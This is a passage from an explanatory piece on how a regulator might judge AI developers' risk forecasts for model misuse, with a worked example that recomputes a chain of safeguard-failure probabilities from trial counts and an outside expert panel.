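Defenders of these forecasts add that people who avoid numbers are still judging the risk. Calling a risk "negligible", for example, is an estimate that is harder to check than a number. A forecast whose level is unreliable can still be useful if it rises or falls for good reasons as evidence comes in.

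Narayanan and Kapoor mostly worry about overestimates, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But their objections apply equally to the low estimate that a developer seeking approval would use. If outsiders can't justify 3%, the developer can't justify 0.0001 for its last link either. Their argument is much weaker against an estimate for the first safeguard, which has 200 comparable cases every year.

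One advantage of leaving out the total is that a regulator can tell whether the risk from a given chain is growing without knowing how large it is. If the first safeguard's failure probability doubles and nothing else changes, the risk doubles, whatever the value of the last link.

A developer can't decide how many dangerous answers are too many without estimating the last link in its risk model, which is how often such an answer leads to catastrophe. Suppose it abandons its headline estimate and allows at most 0.05 dangerous answers a year. If it would tolerate 0.0001 catastrophes a year, it has implicitly assumed 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002 catastrophes per dangerous answer. It would need different limits for advice on biological weapons and for malware, and the ratio between those limits would depend on how often it thinks each leads to catastrophe. Stating these estimates openly at least allows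 others to challenge them.

### Matching the treatment to the link

These methods suit different links, and a regulator can use several in one submission.

| Kind of link | Example | Treatment | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many real cases | First safeguard | Score the forecast, and check it against a bound from past cases | Reviewers miss failures |
| Few real cases, but testers can create more | Second safeguard | Credit only what independent trials support | Real attackers are better than the testers |
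| No cases, and outsiders know as much as the developer | Catastrophe follows | Outside panel, with a floor | Everyone makes the same mistake |
| No cases, and the developer knows most | Emergency plan | Audit, and give no credit for unsupported claims | Good records support a wrong figure |
| No agreed way to estimate it | A new kind of attack | Leave it out of the total and watch for precursors | The alarm level contains a hidden estimate |

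Suppose the developer in the running example replaces its filter with a much better one and applies for approval. It reports a failure probability of 0.002 for the new filter and, because of its emergency plan, 0.0001 for the last link. Its headline estimate is 200 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 a year, far below the limit. The regulator replaces most of these figures.

| Quantity | Developer's figure | Regulator's figure | Basis |
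|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 200 | 200 | Outside count |
| First safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.067 | Upper bound from 30 failures in 600 attempts over three years |
| Second safeguard fails | 0.002 | 0.0063 | Upper bound from 2 failures in 1,000 trials |
| Catastrophe follows, without the plan | (not given) | 0.003 | Median of the outside panel |
| Emergency plan fails | (not given) | 0.51 | Upper bound from 6 failures in 20 audited exercises |
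| Share of dangerous answers that the chain covers | 1 | 0.8 | One-off routes found by testers |

The regulator multiplies the first five figures and divides by the last, which gives about 0.00016 a year. This is 80 times the developer's estimate and above the limit. The result isn't a 95% upper bound, because the panel's 0.003 is a middle estimate that isn't based on any trials.

The developer can still get approval by testing more. If it runs 4,000 trials of the filter and finds 8 failures, the observed rate is the same as before, but the upper bound falls to 0.0036 and the total to 0.000092. The forecasts for the first safeguard are still scored. If the developer forecasts a failure probability above 0.067, the regulator uses the higher figure.

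Approval now depends on the panel. If the regulator had used the most pessimistic panelist's estimate of 0.01 instead of the median, the total would be 0.00031. Further trials couldn't bring the total below the limit, because even if they proved that the filter fails exactly 0.2% of the time, it would still be 0.00017.
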